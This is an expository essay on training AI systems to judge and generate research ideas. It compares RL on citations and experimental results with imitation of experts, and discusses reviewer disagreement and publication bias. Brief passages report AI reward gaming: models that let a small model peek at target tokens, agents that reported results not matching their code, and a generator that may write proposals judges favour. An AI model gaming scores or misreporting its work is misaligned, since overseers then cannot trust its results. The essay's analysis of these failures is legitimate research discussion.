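The model did much better on 50 pairs comparing a human idea with a machine-written one, agreeing with two experts on 98% of them. Part of this accuracy may come from recognizing human writing, since the human idea was automatically labeled as better in some of the training pairs. The team checked this with 60 pairs in which the machine-written idea was better. Accuracy fell to 76.7%, which is still too high for a model that had only learned to prefer human authors.

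### Learning from citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models on citation counts instead of experts' verdicts. They formed 720,341 pairs from papers posted through 2024, matching each pair by field and date. The more-cited paper had to lead by at least eight citations and by at least 30%. The model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and picked one, and RL rewarded it for picking the more-cited paper. Before RL, the models had general training in following instructions but no separate training to imitate reviewers.

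The table gives accuracy under the both-orders rule for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model.

| Test | 4 billion parameters: before → after | 30 billion parameters: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs from the training period | 58.1% → 77.3% | 69.7% → 82.7% |
| 904 pairs of papers from 2025 | 64.7% → 80.9% | 71.7% → 83.1% |
| 611 pairs with different conference review scores | 65.3% → 79.4% | 76.8% → 88.5% |
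| 160 pairs of biology papers | 53.1% → 56.3% | 65.0% → 70.6% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4, without this training, scored 81.6% on the first test. The gains persisted on papers that appeared after the starting models were released, so memory of those papers can't explain the gains. They also persisted when the same computer scientist was an author of both papers in a pair, which makes fame a less likely explanation.

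Some of the improvement came from learning to answer consistently. A smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, but a model that guessed consistently would have scored 50%.

The review-score result suggests that the model learned something close to experts' judgment from citations, but a later test was much less favorable. Xin and colleagues tried a version of the citation-trained judge on their own pairs. It agreed with citations on 60.6% and with conference decisions on only 51.6%. Tong and colleagues' pairs were easier because they came from the top and bottom tenths of each year's submissions, while Xin and colleagues required a gap of only half a point. The judge had also trained on abstracts, which usually report findings, whereas Xin and colleagues gave it proposals without results. Rating a finished paper may therefore be a different skill from predicting whether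 the work will succeed.

In *ReviewGuard*, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on expert reviews with SFT, then used RL to bring its ratings closer to long-term citations. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The main test used the 1,000 most-cited papers among 2,365 that a conference had rejected and another outlet later published.

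| Source of the ratings | Rank correlation with citations |
|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.492 |
| Model after imitating expert reviews | 0.681 |
| Model after RL on citations | 0.776 |

The model trained to imitate expert reviews predicted citations better than the reviewers did. It may have averaged out individual reviewers' quirks, or its pretraining text may have shown which papers became well known. RL improved it further, so starting from expert reviews didn't prevent it from surpassing the reviewers. These figures don't show whether the final model would have been better or worse without the reviews.

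The choice of papers also makes the method look better than it is, because nobody could know in advance which rejected papers would be among the 1,000 most cited. On all 2,365 papers, the final correlation was 0.612.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) reversed the order in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*. Their system learns from outcomes first and from individual experts afterward. It rates quantum-research proposals on six criteria, such as novelty and generality, using only information available when the proposal was written. A "teacher" model with access to later evidence identifies the system's mistakes and rewrites its scoring instructions, while the language model's weights stay fixed. A filter rejects any revision that would reveal an outcome.

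The system then adapts to one researcher at a time, using 15 of that person's choices between pairs of proposals. It starts with the general weights for the six criteria, adjusts them to fit those choices, and adds special rules when the weights aren't enough. Researchers sometimes disagreed about which proposal in a pair was better, so a model that imitates many experts at once may learn an average that few of them share.

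### Learning from measured results

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to predict which of two AI methods would perform better on a set of at least three benchmarks. Both methods came from the same paper, so that they were compared under similar conditions, and the winner was the one that did better on most of the benchmarks. The team used 6,000 pairs for training and tested the model on 1,585 others, which students had checked against the original papers.

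Each test pair included at least one idea from after June 1, 2024, GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff. The model could consult summaries of related papers, but only those from before that date. With these summaries, the original GPT-4.1 scored 51.4%, and SFT on the outcomes raised its score to 77.0%. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5-turbo only from 45.0% to 53.7%, which suggests that a model needs substantial knowledge of recent research to learn much from the outcomes.

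The team also had GPT-4.1 write explanations, kept some that led to the right answer, and trained the model to imitate them. Its accuracy was then 48.0%, slightly lower than before this training. A correct prediction evidently doesn't guarantee useful reasoning, much as Rahman and colleagues found with Llama's answers in mathematics.

Wen and colleagues compared the system with 25 experts in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language. Five experts judged each of 45 difficult pairs, taking about nine minutes per pair.

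| Judge | Correct out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 (48.9%) |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterward | 27 (60.0%) |
| Trained GPT-4.1 with retrieval | 29 (64.4%) |

The model's lead of seven pairs is too small to measure its advantage precisely, and the experts, unlike the model, hadn't practiced on 6,000 examples with answers. Still, their result matters for the value of demonstrations, because a model that copied their majority verdicts perfectly would have scored 48.9% on these pairs, no better than guessing. Experts may judge ideas much better when they choose their own projects, since they have more time and can discuss an idea or run a small trial.

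The strictest test to guard against remembered answers used 33 pairs of ideas from unpublished projects. Other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. The system got 21 pairs right, or 63.6%. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a consistent guesser would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether the system relied on superficial shortcuts. It stayed accurate when they added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas. They then had a language model suggest 289 features that might influence the system, such as greater technical detail. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the winner had more of the feature and 68.5% on the rest. The system seems to rely on such features somewhat, but they don't account for most of its success.

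### The closest test of a warm start

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained the same model with RL alone and with SFT before RL. The model had to predict which of two ideas scored higher on a particular benchmark. They collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and used 10,619 for training and 869 for testing.

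The team tried two kinds of SFT. Direct SFT trained the model to name the winner without explaining its choice. The model was learning from outcomes here, since no expert had predicted the answers. SFT on reasoning also trained it to imitate an explanation. The explanations for 170 pairs came from papers that had compared the two methods and discussed why one did better. GPT-5 wrote explanations for a larger set of 1,369 pairs.

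The table shows the results for a Qwen3 model with eight billion parameters, again under the both-orders rule. DAPO and Dr. GRPO are variants of the RL method used for DeepSeek-R1. The last column uses pairs that Wen and colleagues collected.

| Training | NLP | Other fields | Wen and colleagues' pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, but allowed to reason | 25.3% | 12.6% | 20.1% |
| Direct SFT | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
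| DAPO alone | 72.7% | 46.0% | 65.9% |
| SFT on papers' reasoning, then DAPO | 71.4% | 48.4% | 61.8% |
| SFT on papers' reasoning, then Dr. GRPO | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| SFT on GPT-5's reasoning, then DAPO | 68.9% | 41.1% | 56.5% |

GPT-5 itself scored 61.1% in NLP and 46.0% in the other fields, which included speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules.

Direct SFT did best in NLP, but in other fields SFT on papers' reasoning followed by RL scored about 3 points higher. Mule and colleagues interpret this as more robust learning. However, every score in other fields is below the 50% that a consistent guesser would get, so a model can gain a few points by contradicting itself less often, without getting better at predicting which idea will work.

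The effect of the warm start is the difference between DAPO alone and DAPO preceded by SFT on papers' reasoning. The warm-started model scored 1.4 points lower in NLP and 4.1 lower on Wen and colleagues' pairs, but 2.4 higher in other fields, so the warm start did not consistently raise or lower accuracy. Training the model to copy GPT-5's explanations before DAPO led to lower accuracy than DAPO alone on all three tests.

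The SFT stage did improve the explanations. With DAPO alone, the model stopped giving reasons partway through training, though it still received the reward for correct formatting. When the team penalized short responses, the model repeated the same few sentences. The model that had first been trained to imitate papers' reasoning kept writing coherent explanations under DAPO. Under Dr. GRPO, even after SFT, a model drifted toward superficial reasons, such as calling an idea "more recent" when neither description gave a date.

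As a test of whether imitating experts helps, the experiment leaves several things uncontrolled:

- The explanations came from authors who already knew the results. They demonstrate how researchers explain a success, which may differ from how they predict one.
- The imitation stage was tiny, and the model scored only 37.5% after it. A larger set of expert predictions might have helped more or done more harm.
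- The team changed the reward and the anchor penalty when DAPO alone went wrong, so the two runs may not have had identical settings.
- Dr. GRPO has no matching run without SFT, so its good results could come from the RL method.
- Qwen3 had already learned to reason before any of this training, and each method has just one reported score.

The NLP test also guards less well against memorized answers than the test by Wen and colleagues does. Its ideas came from the same leaderboards and years as the training ideas, and Qwen3 may have been trained on the original papers. The pairs from other fields came from 2024 or later, but a model released in 2025 could have been trained on some of those too.

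A cleaner experiment would start with predictions that experts made before the results were known. One copy of a model would learn to imitate these predictions and another would not, and both would then train on the same outcomes. No known experiment has done this.

Even that experiment would reveal little about exploration. When there are only two possible answers, a guesser is right half the time, so RL has plenty of successes to reinforce from the start. As one would expect, Tong and colleagues' citation-trained judges improved without first imitating experts. Producing a good idea, by contrast, requires a model to find it among an enormous number of possibilities.

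### Producing new ideas

A judge can help by choosing among another model's ideas. Xin and colleagues generated seven ideas for each of 60 topics and had several models, including one they had trained, pick the best. Leaving out ties, two experts preferred the trained model's choice to GPT-5.5's in 63.3% of cases, a difference that could be due to chance. Selection can't produce an idea better than the best of the seven.

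Tong and colleagues also used their citation-trained judge to train an idea generator. For each of 4,000 recent papers, the generator proposed a group of follow-up ideas, and the judge compared every pair. Each idea's reward was the share of the others that it beat. After RL, the 30-billion-parameter generator's ideas beat the original model's 81.5% of the time in a vote by three other language models.

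Much of that gain didn't depend on learning from citations. The generator still won 73.0% of the time when an untrained judge supplied the rewards. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the generator may have learned to write proposals that language models rate highly. Earlier studies by Chenglei Si and colleagues found that model-generated ideas often looked convincing but worked poorly when researchers tried them.

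Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, avoided this problem by testing the ideas in experiments. A language model proposed a change to a training program, another wrote the code, and the system ran it and measured the result. One task was to improve an RL method for teaching mathematics to a small model, which reached 48.0% accuracy when trained with the original program. The other was to make a small language model learn faster.

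The team used the measured results as rewards to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with RL. Ideas that failed to run received a reward of zero. On the mathematics task, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds of 256 ideas each. That is below the original program's 0.48, partly because the failed ideas lower the average. The score of the best idea in each round did not clearly improve on either task.

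The ideas also became more alike. On the language-modeling task, two simple changes accounted for 51 of 128 ideas in the first round and 119 of 128 in the last. One swapped a standard component for a similar one, and the other averaged the model's weights over recent training steps. The generator's reasoning became much shorter. Ideas that followed long reasoning more often failed to run, so Si and colleagues suspect that RL taught the generator to avoid complicated proposals.

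This follows from rewarding the average. Suppose a safe idea always gives 50% accuracy, while an ambitious one gives 70% but runs successfully only one time in ten. The safe idea earns an average reward of 0.50 and the ambitious one 0.07, so RL favors the safe idea. A researcher who can make ten attempts might prefer the ambitious one, because a single success is enough. The two changes that came to dominate were already common before RL began, so training strengthened an existing tendency.

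Si and colleagues tried showing the model its earlier ideas, rewarding longer reasoning, and penalizing similar proposals. They saw no clear gains in the first rounds and stopped these runs early.

Evolutionary search did better without changing any weights. In each round, the system gave a language model earlier ideas and their results, with instructions to propose some new ideas that combined the successful ones and others that differed from everything in the prompt. Within ten rounds, the search reached 69.4% on the mathematics task, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. On the other task, it cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 minutes, while the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

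The search isn't directly comparable with RL, because it used stronger models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. But it needed far fewer experiments. It tried 500 ideas on the mathematics task, compared with about 10,000 for RL, and 800 on the other task, compared with about 8,700.

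## Which of these conditions hold for research judgment

Research lacks most of the conditions that let AlphaGo Zero succeed without human games. But research covers many kinds of task, and some are much closer to Go than others. The table compares research with three of the games on the conditions that mattered in the earlier cases.

| Condition | Go | StarCraft II | Seven-player Diplomacy | Research |
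|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early success for an untrained learner | Yes, one side wins every game | Wins against copies of itself, but almost never finds a good strategy | Yes, against copies of itself | Almost never |
| Time per trial | Eight games finished per second in training | About ten minutes of play | Short among programs, long with people | Minutes to many years |
| Exact rules for looking ahead | Yes | AlphaStar had no model to search with | Yes, but other players' orders are secret | Only in formal proofs and some simulations |
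| Score the learner can trust | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Opponents of matching strength | Copies of itself | A league of learners | Copies of itself, which may not play like people | None |
| Best options in the human record | Some missing | Unknown | Yes, when the partners are people | Unknown |
| Failures in the human record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly missing |
| Success depends on other people's acceptance | No | No | Yes | Often |

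### First successes and graded practice

A network with random weights couldn't write a readable research proposal. The language models that learned to judge or produce research ideas were all pretrained on human text first, so none of them learned research judgment from scratch. Developers can still decide whether to add a stage in which the model copies researchers' choices.

For some tasks, general pretraining is enough to produce early successes. Before training a model on experimental results, Si and colleagues asked several models for 50 ideas each on the mathematics task. The original program reached 48.0% accuracy. The best idea from Qwen3-235B, an open model, reached 50.2%, and the best from Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 60.4%. RL could reinforce successes like these without further imitation of experts.

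Successes are much rarer when the choice is a research program, a line of work that a group follows for years. Suppose one program in 10,000 leads to a major discovery and each takes five years to show results. An organization running 1,000 programs at a time would wait about 50 years, on average, for its first success.

Self-play also gave AlphaGo Zero an opponent about as strong as itself, so it won about half its games whether it was playing at random or better than any human. Research problems don't adjust to the researcher's skill, so a beginner who takes on one that is far too hard fails every time and gets no sign of which attempt came closest. Developers can put together a series of problems that get harder, starting, for example, with small results that a model can rediscover in an hour. But if those results appear in the pretraining text, the model may remember them and get no practice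 in judgment.

### How many trials research allows

Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero's longer run used 29 million games in about 40 days. A laboratory running 1,000 research projects in parallel would need 29,000 consecutive rounds to get the same number of outcomes. That would take about 560 years if each project took a week, or about 3.3 years if each were an hour-long experiment.

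The last column of the table below gives the time for 10,000 outcomes, roughly the number of ideas that Si and colleagues tested in their RL run on the mathematics task.

| Length of one project | 29 million outcomes | 10,000 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 1.4 years | 4 hours |
| 1 hour | 3.3 years | 10 hours |
| 1 week | 560 years | 10 weeks |
| 2 years | 58,000 years | 20 years |

Nobody knows how many outcomes a learner needs to acquire research judgment. A pretrained model starts much further along than AlphaGo Zero did, so 29 million outcomes may be far more than it needs. But 10,000 may be too few, since Si and colleagues' run raised the average result without clearly improving the best one. AlphaGo Zero also learned more from each game than who won, because its search supplied better move probabilities for every position, while an experiment often gives only one number for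 a whole proposal.

More GPUs would let researchers finish a large number of short experiments sooner, but they wouldn't make citations arrive any faster. Each of Si and colleagues' language-modeling runs took 25 minutes on eight GPUs, and the team ran 128 at a time. At that rate, 29 million runs would take about 11 years, and ten times as many GPUs would reduce this to about one year.

Running all the projects at once wouldn't solve the problem either. A laboratory that ran 29 million week-long projects in parallel would have all its outcomes in a week, but it would have chosen every project with its initial judgment. AlphaGo Zero improved because each stronger network generated the games that trained the next one.

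### Looking ahead without exact rules

AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds before each move. At that rate, it could have run six million during one 25-minute experiment. A system learning research judgment therefore can't try out thousands of experiments before choosing one.

Formal mathematics is an exception, because a proof checker applies exact rules to every step. A program can try a step, have it checked immediately, and go back if it leads nowhere. But the checker doesn't test whether a theorem was worth proving, so it helps much more with finding proofs than with choosing questions.

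In other fields, a model trained to predict results can reduce the number of experiments a search needs. Suppose one idea in 10,000 is excellent, and a predictor selects every excellent idea but also 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 ideas it would select about 101, so the laboratory would need only about a hundredth as many experiments to find the excellent one. But the other 100 would be selected by mistake. If selection by the predictor were the only reward, RL would teach the learner to produce more ideas like those 100.

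### Scores that can mislead the learner

Machine-scored experiments are easier to cheat than Go, where the rules settle who has won. Si and colleagues' language-modeling task measured how well a small model predicted the next token. During development, models several times proposed changes that let the small model see tokens it was supposed to predict. The team prevented this by making the small model predict one token at a time in the final test.

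Even without cheating, a good score may not mean that an idea is useful. Si and colleagues warn that the ideas that do best in short runs on small models may not help larger models or carry over to other data. Ideas that failed to run got zero reward, which also penalized some promising ideas, probably complicated ones most of all.

Expert ratings given before an experiment are another possible reward, but they can be systematically wrong. *rTaste* (2026), a paper on how well research agents judge early-stage work, describes blind comparisons in which experts rated language models' ideas as more novel than human ones. That advantage disappeared once researchers carried out the ideas. Agents can't safely grade their own work either. In studies the paper cites, they reported results that didn't match their code.

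### Experts who disagree

Peer reviews offer many examples of experts judging research, but the experts often disagree. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has measured this disagreement in two experiments by having two committees review the same papers independently. The first, in 2014, covered 166 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second, which covered 882 papers in 2021. The table compares the committees' decisions with random decisions at the same acceptance rates.

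| Measure | Committees in 2021 | Random decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 23.0% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee didn't accept | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Papers picked as highlights that the other committee didn't pick | 88.8% | 96.9% |

Some of these disagreements were minor. In a survey about the disputed papers, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline. But the committees agreed least about the best papers. One picked 29 papers as highlights and the other picked 25, and only three were on both lists. About a third of the time, even co-authors disagreed about which of their joint papers was better.

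Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, estimated how much of a review score is personal opinion. Both had chaired the 2014 conference. They modeled the score that reviewer j gives to paper i as

y_ij = f_i + b_j + ε_ij

Here f_i is the part of the score that reviewers would share, b_j is how generous reviewer j is in general, and ε_ij is that reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. The estimated variances were 1.28 for f, 0.24 for b and 1.27 for ε. Once the chairs had corrected for generosity, personal opinion accounted for about half of the remaining variation.

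A model that imitates thousands of reviewers can average out much of their personal opinion and learn mainly f. But reviewers can share a view and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both judged papers by the number of references would make consistent but incorrect decisions.

They then compared the scores with citations seven years later. The correlation was 0.05 among accepted papers, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.22 among the rejected papers they could trace, so reviewers seem better at recognizing weak papers than at ranking strong ones. Part of the difference may be statistical, because accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which tends to lower a correlation. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

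Reviewer disagreement weakens demonstrations most at the top of the scale, where good research judgment would be most valuable. It also weakens outcome labels when the outcome is conference acceptance, since a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. It doesn't affect measured experimental results.

### Failures missing from the record

A Go record includes the loser's moves, but many failed research projects leave no public record. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) followed 221 survey experiments from one research program. Studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than studies with null results (no clear effect). Most of this gap arose before peer review, because researchers often didn't write up null results.

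Published results can also make a failure look like a success. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared journal articles with the US Food and Drug Administration's assessments of 74 trials. The agency considered 38 trials positive, and all but one were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that suggested a positive result. A reader of the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the agency considered only 51% positive.

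Rejected papers can be hard to find too. Cortes and Lawrence searched for all 1,264 papers that the 2014 conference had turned down and found only 680. Some of the others may have appeared under new titles, but many would probably be missing from a training set of public papers.

Leaving failures out of demonstrations may do only limited harm. A published paper still records a choice that led to a result, and the AlphaStar team chose to end its imitation stage with games that strong players had won. But published papers rarely show a researcher deciding to abandon an idea, which is an important part of research judgment.

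Outcome labels are worse affected, because the learner can't work out how often each kind of project succeeds. Suppose researchers try 100 projects of a kind that succeeds half the time and 100 of a kind that succeeds 5% of the time. If they publish only the successes, both kinds seem to succeed every time. If they also publish a fifth of the failures, the apparent success rates are 83% and 21%. The learner can now tell which kind succeeds more often, but it still greatly overestimates both rates.

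Most of the experiments with citations and benchmarks compared two ideas that had both appeared in papers, so they didn't test whether a model can recognize ideas that researchers abandon. A laboratory can avoid this problem in its own work by recording every attempt, as Si and colleagues' automated system did.

### Acceptance by other researchers

As in Diplomacy, success in research often depends on other people. Tong and colleagues argue that other researchers are more likely to reuse and extend work that fits the community's taste, and that citations reflect this. If influence is the goal, a learner needs information about people, which it can't get by practicing alone. But Fan and colleagues emphasize that taste varies between researchers, so there may be no single convention to learn.

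Measured results depend less on acceptance. A new battery material stores the same amount of energy whatever reviewers think of it, although someone still has to fund and manufacture it. Mathematics is an intermediate case. A proof's validity doesn't depend on whether anyone likes it, but its ideas influence the field only if other mathematicians take them up.

The last point became a public dispute in September 2026. On September 8, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026, *After Math*). Three days later, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao, objected to AI companies' use of such problems as benchmarks (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

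They argue that solving famous problems used to be a good measure of progress because it required new insights. Other mathematicians then studied and simplified each solution until students could learn it. An AI system can now produce the solution without anyone going through that process. The declaration adds that AI-conceived ideas need willing mathematicians to develop them and connect them to the rest of the field. Mathematicians may not be willing. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that a group of mathematicians founded the Association for Human Mathematics the same week.

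For a learner, this is a problem with the reward. Even if a proof checker gave a perfectly reliable score, RL could still train the learner to choose problems whose solutions teach people very little. In a post the day before the declaration, Tao (2026) listed "new targets located" among the things lost when AI goes straight for a solution. Choosing a good problem often leads to better questions, but a reward for solving the problem doesn't count them.

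Human examples could supply some of what this reward leaves out, because mathematicians' choices reflect more than a wish to finish proofs. But Tao also says that mathematicians often understate the playful, indirect side of their work and emphasize the problems they solve. A model that imitates their papers may therefore learn little about how they explore.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind rejects the objection. He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding changes. Mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs, as well as arguments spread over thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He thinks a community could learn to interpret AI's results in the same way.

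Nguyen's reply makes it plausible that people will eventually understand many of these results, but it gives a learner no reason to prefer the ones that would teach people most. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations" as well as new proofs. RL could reward such explanations too, but people would probably have to judge them. Each judgment would take time, and the learner might find ways to make explanations sound illuminating when they aren't.

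### Choosing an experiment and choosing a research program

Choosing among machine-scored experiments that take little compute resembles Go in some respects. A learner can make thousands of attempts, gets a score soon after each one, and doesn't need anyone's approval. Its own records include the failures. The main differences are that the learner can't use exact rules to look ahead and that a high score may not carry over to larger experiments.

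Choosing a research program has much more in common with StarCraft II, where a learner loses more often when it first tries aircraft. A research group that moves to a new approach may publish less for several years while it builds equipment and learns the methods. If the reward is next year's results, RL will discourage the move even when it would eventually lead to better results. The group also needs reviewers, funders and other researchers to take its new work seriously, so its success depends on other people, as it does in Diplomacy.

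Many decisions fall between these two, such as which three-month project a student should take on. A learner could practice on hour-long experiments and then apply what it learned to longer projects. None of the studies on research ideas has shown that judgment learned this way would transfer.

### The case against copying experts and the case for it

The case against copying experts is that a model may learn their habits and rarely propose good questions that the field has neglected. Suppose a pretrained model would propose such a question once in 1,000 attempts, and training it to copy experts reduces this to once in 100,000. In 10,000 attempts, the original model would propose the question about ten times, while the trained one would have less than a 10% chance of proposing it at all. Research outcomes are also scarce, so RL has few chances to correct the habit. The developer may also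 gain little from copying experts, since reviewers' scores hardly predicted which accepted papers would be influential.

Copying experts can help because a learner may otherwise learn almost nothing from scarce outcomes. Rahman and colleagues' weaker language model mostly memorized answers when it had few rewards, until better pretraining and worked examples changed how it reasoned. Experts can also rule out many bad projects even if they can't rank the good ones. Suppose one in 1,000 conceivable projects is worth doing, compared with one in ten of those that experts would consider. A laboratory that chose 200 projects at random would expect 20 successes from the experts' list and 0.2 from all conceivable projects.

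The real benefit of an extra imitation stage would be smaller, because pretraining already teaches a model something about which projects are sensible. If one in 20 of the model's own proposals were worth doing, the laboratory would expect ten successes without the extra stage. Adding it would double that number, at the risk of making neglected questions even harder to find.

When trials take few resources, a learner can reduce that risk by sometimes acting at random. This would achieve little here, because if the laboratory gave 20 of its 200 projects to ideas chosen at random from everything conceivable, it would expect 0.02 successes from them. To find a neglected question, it would need some reason to expect work on that question to succeed, such as a measurement that has recently become cheap or a result that contradicts an accepted theory.
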